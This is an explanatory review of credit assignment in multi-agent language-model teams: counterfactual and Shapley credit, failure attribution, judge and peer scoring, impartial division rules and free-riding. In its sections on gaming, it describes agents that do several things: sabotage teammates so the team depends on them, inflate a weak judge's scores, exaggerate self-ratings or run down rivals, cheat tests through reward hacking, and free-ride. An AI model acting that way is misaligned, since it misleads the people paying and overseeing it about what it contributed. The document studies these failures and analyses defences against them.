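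With a different training algorithm, CCPO won four comparisons, lost three and tied three. One of the losses was on MATH500, where the Olmo 3 7B model scored 84.4% instead of 87.0%. When the thinker and solver were different models, it won three comparisons and lost two. (The paper also tests a second method, SEPO, which adjusts the reward using the agents' ratings of themselves and each other.)

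A small advantage is roughly what the theory predicts. The solver's score alone doesn't depend on what the thinker wrote, so subtracting it reduces noise at best and leaves the average direction of training unchanged. Under a shared reward, a useless thinker does get rewarded whenever the solver succeeds. But the reward goes to all its messages alike, and the effects cancel out on average. (CCPO also rescales the credit and limits its size, which can change the direction somewhat.)

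### What to put in the agent's place

SHARP and CCPO both delete an agent, but a developer could also replace it with a weaker one or have it write a new message. Which option the developer chooses can matter more than how precisely the contribution is measured. For example, if the software team scores 100 with the plan it used, that score can be compared with the team's score under each alternative.

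| Comparison | Team's score | Planner's credit |
|---|---:|---:|
| No planner | 60 | 40 |
| A cheaper planner | 85 | 15 |
| The same planner's other plans, on average | 95 | 5 |

Deleting the planner shows whether the team needs one at all. A client who can hire other planners would learn more from replacing this one with a cheaper planner, because that shows how much extra this planner is worth. Resampling the plan, as in Ben-Gal and Tong's retention, shows which plans training should encourage. A client can't use the resulting credits to set the planner's pay, because they average to zero over the planner's own plans, however good those plans are.

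Deletion also changes what the other agents read. The coder gets a prompt with no plan, which it may never see in normal work. Chen and colleagues prove that this shifts the credit of every message the agent might have sent by the same amount, and that extra runs don't remove the shift. The agent's possible messages are therefore still ranked correctly, but comparisons between agents can be wrong. In a three-agent maths team, they looked at 52 questions where the first agent's message had a large influence and the choice of message affected the score. Deleting the message changed the average score on a question by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The changes went in both directions, so they averaged only 0.02.

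Their own method, C3, uses resampling. At a given point in the run, it samples several messages the agent might send. For each one, it rewinds the team to that point, inserts the message, and lets the remaining agents finish the job a few times. A message's credit is the average score that follows it minus the average score that follows the alternatives. Zhang's survey of team training, which covers work up to May 2026, found no other method that explicitly estimates counterfactual credit for single messages.

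Chen and colleagues used C3 to train a two-agent team and repeated the training five times. Accuracy on MATH500 averaged 82.8%, compared with 74.5% for a method that gives every message in a run the same score and 69.3% for one that uses a critic. These teams could write at most 512 tokens per message. In a second experiment with a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained model scored 88.5% and C3 raised this to 89.5%. Much of the larger gain in the first experiment may therefore have come from learning to fit an answer into a short message.

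C3's extra runs add less computation than might be expected, because rewinding reuses everything the team wrote before the message. In the second experiment, C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than the method with a critic.

### When a rerun measures the right thing

A rerun is informative only if it starts from the same situation as the original run. Zhang's survey of credit assignment makes this precise. An evaluator restores the exact state before an action, then tries both the actual action and a comparison action. If everything that follows is governed by the same rules, including how the other agents behave, when the run stops and how it is scored, the average difference in score is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect relative to the comparison. Changing the comparison action, or the agents that finish the job, changes what is being estimated.

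Without restoration, a text log may not show whether an action helped or hurt, as with the tester that sometimes rewrites a file. In Zhang's formal version of that example, the hidden condition is a fair coin flip, and the tester rewrites the file on heads and leaves it alone on tails. If rewriting always works and leaving the file alone works only on tails, always rewriting raises the success rate from 50% to 100% compared with never rewriting. If leaving it alone always works and rewriting works only on heads, always rewriting lowers the rate from 100% to 50%. Every logged run succeeds under both explanations, so a longer log wouldn't help to choose between them, but restoring the hidden condition and trying both actions would.

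In some teams, each agent reads only the task and the other agents' messages, so restoring that text recreates the situation exactly. Chen and colleagues also allow for random events, such as a tool that returns a random sample, as long as the rerun draws them again from the same distribution. They give no guarantee when something that affects the result is neither recorded nor redrawn. A software team would have to restore the code, the installed packages and any database the tests use, and it might not be able to restore a website that has since changed.

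Feeding the same text back into a model can also give slightly different results from letting the model continue uninterrupted. Zhang therefore recommends repeating runs that should be identical to see how much they vary.

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid reruns by having a language model read the record of one run and trace each point in the final output back to the messages it came from. Suppose one agent finds a fact, a second rewrites it, and a third answers using the original version. The first and third agents are enough to produce the answer, so each gets half the credit and the second gets none.

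In a medical question-answering team with three agents, this method took 85.7% fewer model calls than a full Shapley calculation, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.814. But Jiang and colleagues prove that the two methods agree only under certain conditions, including that everything relevant is visible. The case of the tester with the hidden condition doesn't meet that requirement. They also found that some agents contributed little to the output but could still do a lot of damage when they went wrong.

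### How many runs it takes

Language models give different outputs on different runs, so one rerun says little about an agent's average effect. Suppose a team succeeds 50% of the time without the planner and 60% of the time with it. A developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. By the standard formula, each version of the team needs about

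(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² = 384

runs, and a slightly more careful calculation gives about 390. If the planner raised the success rate by only five points, each version would need nearly 1,600.

Ten agents can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups, counting the empty one. A thorough Shapley calculation might require running each group 390 times, or about 400,000 runs in total. Leave-one-out credit for all ten agents needs only the full team and the ten teams of nine, or about 4,300 runs at 390 per team.

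Developers can also estimate Shapley values by averaging each agent's added points over a random sample of the orders in which the team could assemble. This avoids testing every group, but it adds sampling error. In the software team, the tester adds from 0 to 30 points depending on the order. An estimate from 50 random orders would typically be off by about two points, even if the developer knew every group's score exactly.

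Credit is harder to estimate in larger teams, though the number of agents isn't the only difficulty. Chen and colleagues compared four opening messages, with four continuations each, in teams of different sizes. They split the continuations in half and checked whether both halves ranked the messages the same way. The correlation between the halves was 0.64 for teams of two, 0.16 for three, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten.

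Their formula for the noise in an estimate has no term for the size of the team. If n messages share B continuations, and scores after the same message have variance σ², the noise has variance

σ² n² / (B (n − 1))

The teams differ mainly in how much the opening message matters. In the team of ten, the first agent only restates the problem, and one restatement is about as good as another. Based on Chen and colleagues' figures, ranking these restatements as reliably as the messages in the two-agent team would take roughly 230 continuations of each instead of four.

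Estimates can be noisier for training than for payment, because random errors tend to cancel over thousands of updates. SHARP, for example, masks each worker only once per run. Errors can't cancel for a client who pays for a single job, though an owner whose agent does thousands of jobs may care only about the average.

### Tracing a failure to one agent

After a failed run, a developer may want to know which agent made the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) made this a standard task with the Who&When benchmark, which draws on failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. *ReCast* (2026) formally defines the underlying test, which replaces one action with a correct one, keeps the earlier history unchanged, and reruns the system from that point.

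Who&When relies on people's judgement of what such a test would show. A model that names the marked agent and step has matched that judgement, but correcting the step might not have saved the run. Labels can also reward the shortcut of always blaming the last step. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites research showing that this is right 67% to 96% of the time on several existing benchmarks.

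Their benchmark tests each diagnosis by rerunning part of the task with a proposed correction. It contains 62 failed runs in which a single agent did office work for a simulated online shop, such as issuing refunds. A model reads the record of a run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The software restores the shop to its exact state before that step, makes the replacement, and has the original agent continue from there in five separate trials. The model's score is the success rate after the replacement minus the success rate after replaying the original action.

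This subtraction matters because restarting from a random step with no correction succeeded 27.7% of the time. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra raised it by 42.9 points and Claude Fable 5.1 by 36.1, although the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. With only 62 runs, none of the differences between models was statistically significant. Always intervening at the last step lowered one strong model's score from 45.2 to 28.1.

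In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because its email was missing or incomplete. Most models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded four or five times out of five, compared with once with the original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund from one step earlier. The agent then failed all five times, compared with three successes out of five with the original refund.

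Agreeing with other models about where a run went wrong was a different skill from repairing the run. GPT-6 Astra picked the step models chose most often in 87% of runs, more than any other model, but ranked eighth at repairing runs.

Using the benchmark to find a team's faulty step raises a further problem, because knowing which correction would fix the result doesn't establish who was to blame. Suppose the planner misreads a request, the coder notices something odd but doesn't ask, and the tester checks the code against the faulty plan. Correcting any one of these actions might prevent the failure. Who&When attributes the failure to the earliest one, so the planner takes all the blame, even though the tester is responsible for catching such mistakes.

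*Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) deals with this by looking for all the smallest sets of changes that would repair a run. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples individual steps and uses Shapley values when steps interact, though its tests use artificial examples with known answers. A client who wants to deduct pay for mistakes would still have to agree beforehand with the agents' owners on how to split the blame.

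### Making the team fail without you

An agent can raise its leave-one-out credit by doing better work, or by making the others less able to work without it, as the planner did with its private format. The rest of this section is an argument about how such gaming could work. None of the experiments above included an agent that deliberately tried it, and the CCPO paper leaves adversarial agents to future work.

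More accurate measurement does not prevent the trick. If the planner switched to its private format on an earlier job, restoring the exact state before the current job also restores the unreadable files. The coder and the tester would then score only 40 without the planner, so a credit of 60 correctly answers the client's question.

The planner's gain depends on the comparison. It gains 20 points under deletion. A cheaper planner that can't read the files might also leave the team at 40, which would raise the original planner's credit under replacement from 15 to 60. Credit under resampling doesn't change, because the planner can read its own format whichever plan it writes.

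SHARP's formula for the planner could encourage this kind of dependence during training, even without deliberate scheming. The planner gets a bonus proportional to the average positive credit of its workers. If it has two workers look up the same fact as a precaution, masking either one changes nothing, so neither earns credit and the planner gets no bonus for them. If it instead gives each worker a different essential piece, masking any worker makes the run fail, and the planner gets the full bonus.

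Suppose the full bonus is worth as much as the shared reward for a right answer. A careful plan that always succeeds but has no essential workers would earn 0.9, ignoring the small bonus for tool calls. A fragile plan in which every worker is essential would earn 1.8 when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, so training would favour it if it succeeded more than half the time. In SHARP's experiments, the share of worker calls that made the difference between failure and success rose from 11.0% to 13.0%. Accuracy rose too, so better planning may well explain the change, but the plans could also have become somewhat more dependent on individual workers.

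Something similar could happen in CCPO. As the thinker becomes more helpful, the solver's reward puts less weight on answering alone. If the solver then gets worse at answering alone, the thinker's credit rises even if its reasoning is no better. The reported results show little sign of a large effect. Removing the thinker after training lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 1.4 to 4.6 points in the three models tested, so the solvers kept most of their accuracy when answering alone.

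The obvious defence is to start the comparison from a version of the project the agent has never touched. A client could keep a copy from before the planner joined and have the coder and tester work from that, which would bring the planner's credit back to 40. On a long project, however, the old copy will stop resembling the current job, and the client will have to separate the planner's sabotage from its legitimate work.

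## Scoring agents with a judge or with teammates' reports

A judge can grade each agent by reading the record of a single run, which takes less compute than counterfactual runs. The agents can also grade one another. Both methods base credit on an opinion of the work, and an agent may find it easier to influence that opinion than to do better work.

### Grading agents from the record

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Effective and Explainable Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (Nagpal, Dong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that people who inspect a team's behaviour often assign credit better than existing methods do. Its method, LLM-MCA, has a language model split the team's reward into one number per agent, which is then used to train that agent. In an extended version, the model also sets each agent an intermediate goal. Both versions far outperformed existing methods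 on simulated tasks, including foraging, warehouse work and a space-themed task in which agents must avoid collisions. The agents in these tests acted by moving around a simulated world, so they could do little to persuade the language model judging them that they deserved more credit.

*Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model to assign credit, for teams that rarely receive a reward. In another method, QLLM, the language model instead reads a description of the task and some example runs, then writes a short program that calculates each agent's credit, according to Zhang. Flattery has no effect on the program, and a developer can inspect it, but agents could still learn to inflate whatever it counts.

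### Keeping the scores secret

Agents that write text can try to impress a judge. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, hide the judge's scores from the agents "to prevent strategic gaming". In their system, each agent has a credibility score that starts at 0.5 and determines how much its answers count. After each question, a judge reads the conversation and the answers, and estimates how much each agent contributed to the team's final answer. The system then updates the scores:

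new credibility = old credibility × (1 + learning rate × contribution × reward)

The reward runs from −1 for a misleading answer to 1 for a good one. With a learning rate of 0.2, the score of an agent responsible for half of a good answer rises from 0.5 to 0.55, and the score of an agent responsible for half of a bad answer falls to 0.45. An agent that contributes nothing stays at 0.5 either way. The formula therefore doesn't penalize free-riding, and an agent that expects the team to fail protects its score best by contributing nothing.

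Ebrahimi and colleagues mostly tested teams of five in which three agents had instructions to introduce subtle errors. Weighting answers by credibility improved accuracy in nearly all their comparisons with an otherwise identical system. With the weighting, Qwen2.5 7B agents answered 75.5% of questions correctly on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, which was 10.5 percentage points higher than without it. Simple majority voting did even better on GSM8K, although most of the voters were adversaries. Some adversaries switched to the right answer during the discussion, so they were probably easier opponents than real attackers.

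The results depended heavily on the judge. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B reduced the Qwen agents' accuracy on GSM8K by 54%. On a sample of 50 coding problems, where GPT-4o mini often misjudged the answers, teams with credibility scores solved 12% to 16%, while a single agent that answered before any discussion solved 32%. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that a judge good enough to fix this might be better used to solve the problems directly.

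Keeping scores secret stops an agent from using them to adjust its behaviour in the next conversation. It gives much less protection during training, which reinforces high-scoring behaviour whether or not the agent sees the score. The owner of a hired agent can also learn from the payments what the judge scores highly.

### A weak judge and a stronger team

*Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored "Private" Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a 2026 Stanford course project by Andrew Park, studied what a team of agents learns when its only reward comes from a judge weaker than the agents. Three copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each with its own trainable add-on, discussed a programming problem in a shared chat and submitted code within eight turns. They were told the chat was private, but the judge, Llama 3.2 3B, read both the chat and the code and gave a score from 0 to 1. Separate software ran the real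 tests, but the judge never saw them, and the results were not used in training.

Park compared three ways of turning the judge's score into credit:

- Shared reward: every agent receives the team's score.
- Counterfactual credit: each agent receives the team's score minus the score the judge gives after the agent's contribution is resampled, as in COMA.
- Individual grades: the judge also grades each agent's contribution directly, and each agent receives its own grade.

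Each team trained for 240 steps on 200 problems and then attempted 50 new ones. Park repeated every condition five times with different random seeds. The table shows averages with their standard errors.

| Condition | True pass rate | Judge's score | Overpayment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One agent | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 0.58 ± 0.12 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Team, shared reward | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
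| Team, counterfactual credit | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |
| Team, individual grades | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |

The judge's score exceeded the true pass rate by 0.03 under counterfactual credit and by 0.25 under both of the other team rules. Park concludes that when a team shares a weak judge, each agent's credit should depend on its marginal effect.

The judge often scored failing code too highly. Across all 1,000 test attempts, it gave failing code at least 0.5 in 405 and gave passing code less than 0.5 in only 13. One program that was supposed to count how often a piece of text occurs in a longer one missed overlapping matches and failed the tests, but the judge still gave it 0.8. In another case, the judge praised a team for discussion and peer review although its code failed every test.

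### Did counterfactual credit prevent the gaming?

The small gap between the judge's average score and the pass rate doesn't mean that the judge could tell good code from bad. If 60% of programs pass, a judge that gives every program 0.63 is also only 0.03 too high on average. Park's judge was fairly close to this, giving passing code an average of 0.73 and failing code 0.61 across all conditions. The gap was 0.22 smaller under counterfactual credit than under shared reward, because the pass rate was 0.10 higher and the judge's average score was 0.12 lower.

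The difference in overpayment is about 2.6 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence of a real difference for these models and problems. The difference in pass rates is only about 1.5 standard errors, so the evidence that counterfactual credit produced better code than shared reward is much weaker. All five repetitions used the same 50 test problems, and the project tested only one pair of models. A stronger judge, or tasks other than short coding problems, might give a different result.

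Park also reports that the effect grew with training. From step 120 to step 240, the overpayment fell from 0.10 to 0.03 under counterfactual credit. But it also fell from 0.31 to 0.25 under individual grades, so the difference between the two rules hardly changed.

Theory also gives reason for doubt, because ordinary counterfactual credit reduces noise without changing the average direction of training. It should therefore lead a team towards whatever the judge scores highly, just as shared reward does.

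Park's formula differs from the ordinary one in a way that could explain the result. The team makes four attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets an "advantage", which is its score compared with the average of the four. COMA uses an agent's counterfactual credit as its advantage. Park instead multiplies the team's advantage by the agent's credit. Under shared reward, the multiplier is the judge's score, typically about 0.75. If resampling one agent's messages usually changes the score by 0.05, the multiplier under counterfactual credit is only 0.05, and the updates may be about fifteen times smaller. (Many training programs rescale updates, which would reduce this effect.)

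As printed, the formula can also reward harmful messages and penalize helpful ones. Suppose an attempt does worse than average, with an advantage of −1, and one agent's messages lowered the judge's score by 0.05. Multiplying that agent's credit of −0.05 by the advantage gives +0.05, so training makes the harmful messages more likely. Helpful messages in the same attempt become less likely.

Both effects would weaken the influence of the judge's preferences, so the counterfactual team may have gamed the judge less because it trained less effectively on the judge's score. Still, its true pass rate on the training problems rose by 0.13, almost as much as the 0.15 under shared reward. Training one team with a shared reward and smaller updates, and another with the counterfactual credit as its advantage, would help separate these explanations.

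Park's checks for free-riding are also hard to interpret. Replacing one trained agent with the untrained model changed the judge's score by at most 0.03 in any of the three-agent teams. Park takes this as a sign of little free-riding. But replacing a free-rider would also change the score very little, and the check used the judge's score rather than the real tests. Removing an agent altogether and running the tests would be more informative.

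Park also compared what agents contributed alone and in a team, and found no clear sign that they held back in teams. A simple text classifier predicted from the chat whether an attempt was in the half with the larger overpayment, and was right 67% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The classifier did best on the single agent, which had nobody to collude with, so although Park calls this a collusion probe, it probably detected a style of writing that the judge overrated.

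Showing a judge the test results helps only if agents can't cheat the tests. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), models assigned coding tasks using each coder's past code and pass record. Several models more often chose a coder that had learned to cheat the tests than an honest version of the same coder.

### Using ratings to adjust a verified result

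A developer who can check the final answer doesn't need a judge to decide whether the team succeeded, so ratings can be used just to divide the credit among the agents. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* does this with SEPO, its second method for training a thinker and a solver.

Software first checks the team's answer. Each agent rates itself and its partner on a fixed scale, and SEPO combines an agent's own rating with its partner's rating of it. The agent's weight is its combined rating divided by the total for both agents. Its bonus is this weight minus its average weight over several attempts at the same problem. The reward is

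1 + 0.2 × bonus, if the answer is right

−1 − 0.2 × bonus, if the answer is wrong

Suppose self-ratings and partner ratings count equally, and both agents normally rate themselves and each other 5 out of 10, so each has a weight of 0.5. If the thinker instead rates itself 10 and the solver 1, the thinker's combined rating is 7.5 and the solver's is 3. The thinker's weight rises by 0.21 to 0.71, which raises its reward for a right answer from 1 to 1.04. If the answer is wrong, its reward falls by 0.04 because it takes more of the blame. Exaggerating raises the thinker's average reward if the team gets the problem right more than half the time.

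The ratings can change the reward by at most 0.2, so a right answer always earns at least 0.8 and a wrong one at most −0.8. But the ratings can still strongly affect training, because the training algorithm in SEPO's experiments rescales the rewards for each problem so that their spread is always about the same. If two of four attempts are right and two are wrong, the rescaled rewards are close to +1 and −1. If all four are right and earn 1.02, 1.00, 0.99 and 0.99, the rescaled rewards are about +1.6, 0, −0.8 and −0.8. On problems the team always solves, the ratings alone determine which attempts training encourages, and the updates are just as large as on problems it sometimes fails.

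In the paper's experiments, SEPO was more accurate than shared reward in six comparisons, less accurate in three, and equal in six. The largest gain was 10 points on AMC23, or four questions, again from single training runs. SEPO needs no extra counterfactual runs, so it could be a reasonable alternative to CCPO even with similar accuracy. The accuracy results don't show whether the agents learned to exaggerate, and the paper warns that the ratings can be "noisy or exploitable".

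### How well models rate one another

Even honest ratings may be biased. In *AGENTS-AS-PEERS*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models write 35 questions each, answer all 420, and score one another's answers from 1 to 10. This produced 55,440 scores, excluding self-ratings. In the main version, the models saw the answers in random order and weren't told who had written them.

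Margalit and colleagues then applied the same procedure to questions with known answers. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the models' average peer scores correlated with their accuracy at 0.904, compared with 0.538 for their self-ratings. On GSM8K, the correlation for peer scores was 0.873.

These figures compare 12 models over hundreds of questions, and single answers are harder to rate. For 540 answers to the models' own questions, the correlation between the average peer score and one human's rating was 0.520. So peer ratings may be good enough to compare agents that have done hundreds of jobs, but they are less reliable for dividing the pay for one job.

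Most models scored their own answers higher than their peers did. Hiding names doesn't necessarily prevent this, since a model may recognise its own style. When the models could see names, some received higher scores and others lower ones. When names were hidden but the answers appeared in a fixed order, the model whose answer came first scored 0.39 points higher than it did with random order. But the same model always came first, so this may partly reflect how the judges responded to that model.

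The models also differed in how strictly they scored. Those that received high scores tended to give lower ones, although 12 models are too few to establish a general pattern. Adjusting for strictness moved no model by more than two places in the ranking. One strict rater could matter much more in a team of three, where only two teammates rate each agent.

None of these models had an incentive to rate dishonestly. Margalit and colleagues point out that leaving out self-ratings doesn't make a ranking impartial, because a model can still move up by giving its rivals low scores. If one model rates every rival a point lower, each rival's average falls by only 0.09 in a group of 12, but by 0.5 in a group of three.

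Suppose everyone in the software team rates everyone else 8 out of 10, and the client divides the pay in proportion to the average ratings. Each agent receives a third. If the planner instead gives both teammates 1, their averages fall to 4.5 while its own stays at 8, and its share rises to 47%.

### Reports that can't affect the reporter's share

*Impartial division of a dollar* (de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman, 2008) presents rules that remove this incentive. Each partner reports only how much the others deserve relative to one another. For example, the planner might report that the coder deserves three times as much as the tester. The rules are impartial, meaning that a partner's report never affects its own share. They are also consensual, meaning that if some division agrees with every report, the rule chooses that division.

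For three partners, only one rule has both properties. For 100 points, it gives the planner

100 / (1 + a + b)

where a is the tester's share divided by the planner's, as reported by the coder, and b is the coder's share divided by the planner's, as reported by the tester. The other two shares follow the same pattern.

Suppose the coder reports that the planner and the tester deserve equal shares, so a = 1, and the tester reports that the coder deserves three times as much as the planner, so b = 3. The planner then receives 20. If the planner reports that the coder deserves three times as much as the tester, all the reports are consistent with giving 20 to the planner, 60 to the coder and 20 to the tester.

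| Reports | Planner | Coder | Tester | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All three agree | 20 | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| The planner instead rates the coder and the tester equally | 20 | 42.9 | 33.3 | 96.2 |
| The reports form a circle, each with a ratio of 9 to 1 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 29.7 |

In the second row, the planner's changed report raises the tester's share and lowers the coder's, but leaves its own at 20. It also leaves 3.8 points unassigned. In the last row, each agent reports that one teammate deserves nine times as much as the other. The tester favors the planner, the planner favors the coder, and the coder favors the tester. This leaves more than 70 points unassigned.

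The rule can't hand out these leftovers. Whatever the coder and the tester report, the planner could make some report that would make all three agree, and the consensual property would then fix the planner's share. But the planner's report can't affect its own share, so it must receive that same amount whatever it reports. The same argument fixes the other two shares. De Clippel and colleagues prove that these shares always total less than 100 unless the reports agree exactly.

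A client could keep the leftover points, much as Holmstrom's outside principal keeps money that the team doesn't earn. The client would then gain from disagreements within the team and might be tempted to encourage them.

With four or more agents, a rule can also distribute exactly the full amount. Suppose a reviewer joins the software team. The rule splits the 100 points into four parts of 25 and assigns one part to each agent. For the planner's part, it ignores the planner's reports, uses the other agents' reports to calculate shares for the coder, the tester and the reviewer, and gives the planner whatever is left. It does the same for the other three parts, then adds up each agent's points.

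The rule calculates each agent's leftover without using that agent's reports, and the agent's shares of the other parts depend only on what others report about it, so no agent can change its own total through its reports. This doesn't work with three agents, because once the rule ignores the planner's reports, the only agents left to compare the coder with the tester are the coder and the tester themselves.

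With four agents, two teammates can judge the same pair, so the rule has to combine their opinions, for instance by averaging the ratios. If the reports nearly agree on a division, the result is close to it. De Clippel and colleagues also describe versions in which agents can report that a teammate deserves nothing. Some of these give an agent a zero share only if all its teammates submit reports that agree and give it nothing. A free-rider with one generous teammate would then still receive something.

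Impartiality makes honest reporting safe for an agent that cares only about its share of the current job. But an agent that will compete with its teammates for the next job may still want to make them look bad, and two agents can agree to praise each other. Impartiality also doesn't reward careful reporting, because a tester that never looked at the others' work can invent its report and receive the same share as if it had read everything.

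## Finding and reducing free-riding

A tester that approves code without running it may send the same message as a tester that checked everything and found no faults. If the record doesn't also list the commands each agent ran, a client has to experiment to find out whether the tester contributes.

### Three tests for an idle agent

One experiment is to replace the tester with one that is known to work, which raises the software team's score from 70 to 100. Swapping one idle tester for another changes nothing, which was the weakness of Park's check. But the experiment can still mislead on a single job, because a careful tester also adds nothing when the code has no faults.

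A client who can run the agents' models can instead suppress attention, which a language model uses to draw on earlier text when it predicts each new word. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) suppresses attention to a single message and measures how much the predictions for the next message change. A small change suggests that the message had little effect. This test covers only the next message, so it could miss a warning that the coder acts on ten messages later. It would also give a low score to a tester whose accurate "no faults found" confirmed what the coder already expected.

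Comparing the team with one agent working alone shows whether the extra agents are worth running, but not which agent, if any, is idle. If a team does no better than its coder would alone, the tester may be doing too little work, or the planner's mistakes may cancel out the tester's help. The client can also compare what an agent does alone with what it does in the team, but an agent may rightly do less in a team because its role is narrower.

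### A planner that did all the work

ReMA is a method for training two agents to solve maths problems together. A planner (the "meta-thinking agent") sets out the steps and checks progress, and a reasoner does the calculations. They take turns and run on the same network with different instructions. Training rewards only the final answer and gives every turn in an attempt the same credit.

One problem was to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner noticed the two Ls but overlooked the two Es, so it calculated 2,520 instead of the correct 1,260. The reasoner sent a blank reply, then gave 2,520 as the answer when the planner declared the discussion finished.

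Zhang and colleagues used attention suppression to measure this laziness in a team built on Qwen2.5 7B. Before training, both agents' messages had a substantial effect, and the team answered 75.0% of MATH500 questions correctly. After ReMA training, the reasoner had much less influence than the planner, and accuracy was 74.4%. Instructions against blank or trivial replies narrowed the gap in influence and raised accuracy to 75.6%.

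The fall from 75.0% to 74.4% is only three questions out of 500, so it doesn't show that laziness made the team worse. The change in influence is better evidence that something went wrong. During training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. The ReMA team also scored lower than a single agent trained by reinforcement learning, averaging 52.0% across seven maths benchmarks compared with the single agent's 55.1%.

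### Why short exchanges get larger updates

ReMA makes several attempts at each question and gives each attempt an advantage, which is its score compared with the average score of those attempts. It then divides the update for each turn by the number of turns in the attempt, so that long attempts don't dominate training.

Suppose the reasoner sends a blank reply in one attempt at a question, and the exchange ends after two turns. In another attempt, it works through the problem, and the exchange lasts six turns. The table shows the weight each turn receives if a right answer has an advantage of +1 and a wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

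| Reasoner's reply | Turns | Weight if right | Weight if wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blank | 2 | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| Worked | 6 | +1/6 | −1/6 |

If both attempts are right, they earn the same reward, but training reinforces the blank reply three times as strongly. Zhang and colleagues prove that the shorter attempt gets the larger update unless the longer one's update, before the division, is larger by a factor of at least the ratio of their lengths. They also found that exchanges with blank or copied replies were shorter during the first 20 training steps.

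The last column is a problem for this explanation of laziness, because when both attempts are wrong, training also discourages the blank reply three times as strongly. The paper says the shorter attempt is penalised less, but its formula implies the opposite. If blank and worked replies are right equally often, and their lengths don't depend on whether they are right, the positive and negative updates cancel on average for each kind, so the division creates no preference for blank replies.

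It could still favour them if, for example, blank exchanges that fail tend to be longer than those that succeed. Another, simpler cause may be that the planner runs on the same network as the reasoner, so it can do the calculations itself, and nothing in the reward encourages it to delegate them.

### Rewarding influence and restarts

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Dr. MAMR (short for "Multi-Agent Meta-Reasoning Done Right"), removes the division and adds two rewards. The first is a causal-influence score for each message:

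influence = log P(next message, given the full history) − log P(next message, given the history without this message)

If deleting the planner's message makes the reasoner's actual reply four times less likely, the message scores log 4, or about 1.39. Deleting a blank message should barely change the probability, so a blank scores close to 0. To make the estimate more stable, Dr. MAMR averages the scores of messages with nearly the same meaning across different attempts. The paper calls the score "Shapley-inspired", but the method removes one message at a time, so it is closer to leave-one-out credit. The paper's formula has the subtraction in the opposite order, which would reward idle messages. This is probably a misprint, since both agents' influence grew during training.

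The second reward addresses a side effect of getting the reasoner to work. Longer discussions give it more chances to be misled by its own early mistakes. Dr. MAMR therefore lets it write a restart marker, discard its earlier replies and begin again from the planner's instructions. The software scores a restart by hiding the earlier replies and measuring how the probability of the final answer changes.

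| Final answer | Hiding earlier replies makes it more likely | Hiding earlier replies makes it less likely |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1 | +1 |

Each message's credit is the advantage from the final answer, plus 0.1 times its influence and 0.1 times its restart reward, after rescaling. Models rarely restart unprompted, so Zhang and colleagues first trained them on examples in which GPT-4o had inserted faulty reasoning followed by a restart.

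The next table gives average accuracy, in percent, across the seven benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Training method | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single agent | 45.7 | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| ReMA | 42.6 | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Dr. MAMR | 48.1 | 58.4 | 62.5 |

On MATH500, the 7B team reached 78.6%, answering 21 more questions correctly than with ReMA. The averages give small benchmarks as much weight as large ones, so about a third of the 14B team's average lead over the single agent comes from three extra correct answers on AIME24, which has 30 questions. The single 14B agent scored slightly higher than the team on MATH500 and GSM8K.

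Zhang and colleagues also trained 7B teams with one part of the method missing.

| Version | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full Dr. MAMR | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 |
| With division by turns | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
| Without influence score | 13.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 |
| Without restarts | 16.7 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 |

Every part seems to help, and the influence score helps most. The gaps are at most two questions on AIME24 and four on AMC23, so the seven-point gap on OlympiadBench is more convincing. Restoring the division lowered the OlympiadBench score by 4.5 points, which suggests that the division does some harm even if the paper's explanation is incomplete.

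Having a judge score every turn didn't stop the laziness. Training collapsed after about 30 steps, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. But their formula adds the judge's score to the ratio of the new policy to the old one, rather than to the reward, and this may have caused the collapse instead.

### Being influential without being right

The influence score does not measure whether a message is correct. In the ELLIPSE example, the planner's faulty count would probably have scored well because it determined the final answer.

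Dr. MAMR limits this problem by giving influence a tenth of the weight it gives the final result. But when every attempt at a question fails, the credit from the final result is zero, and influence can steer training towards persuasive mistakes.

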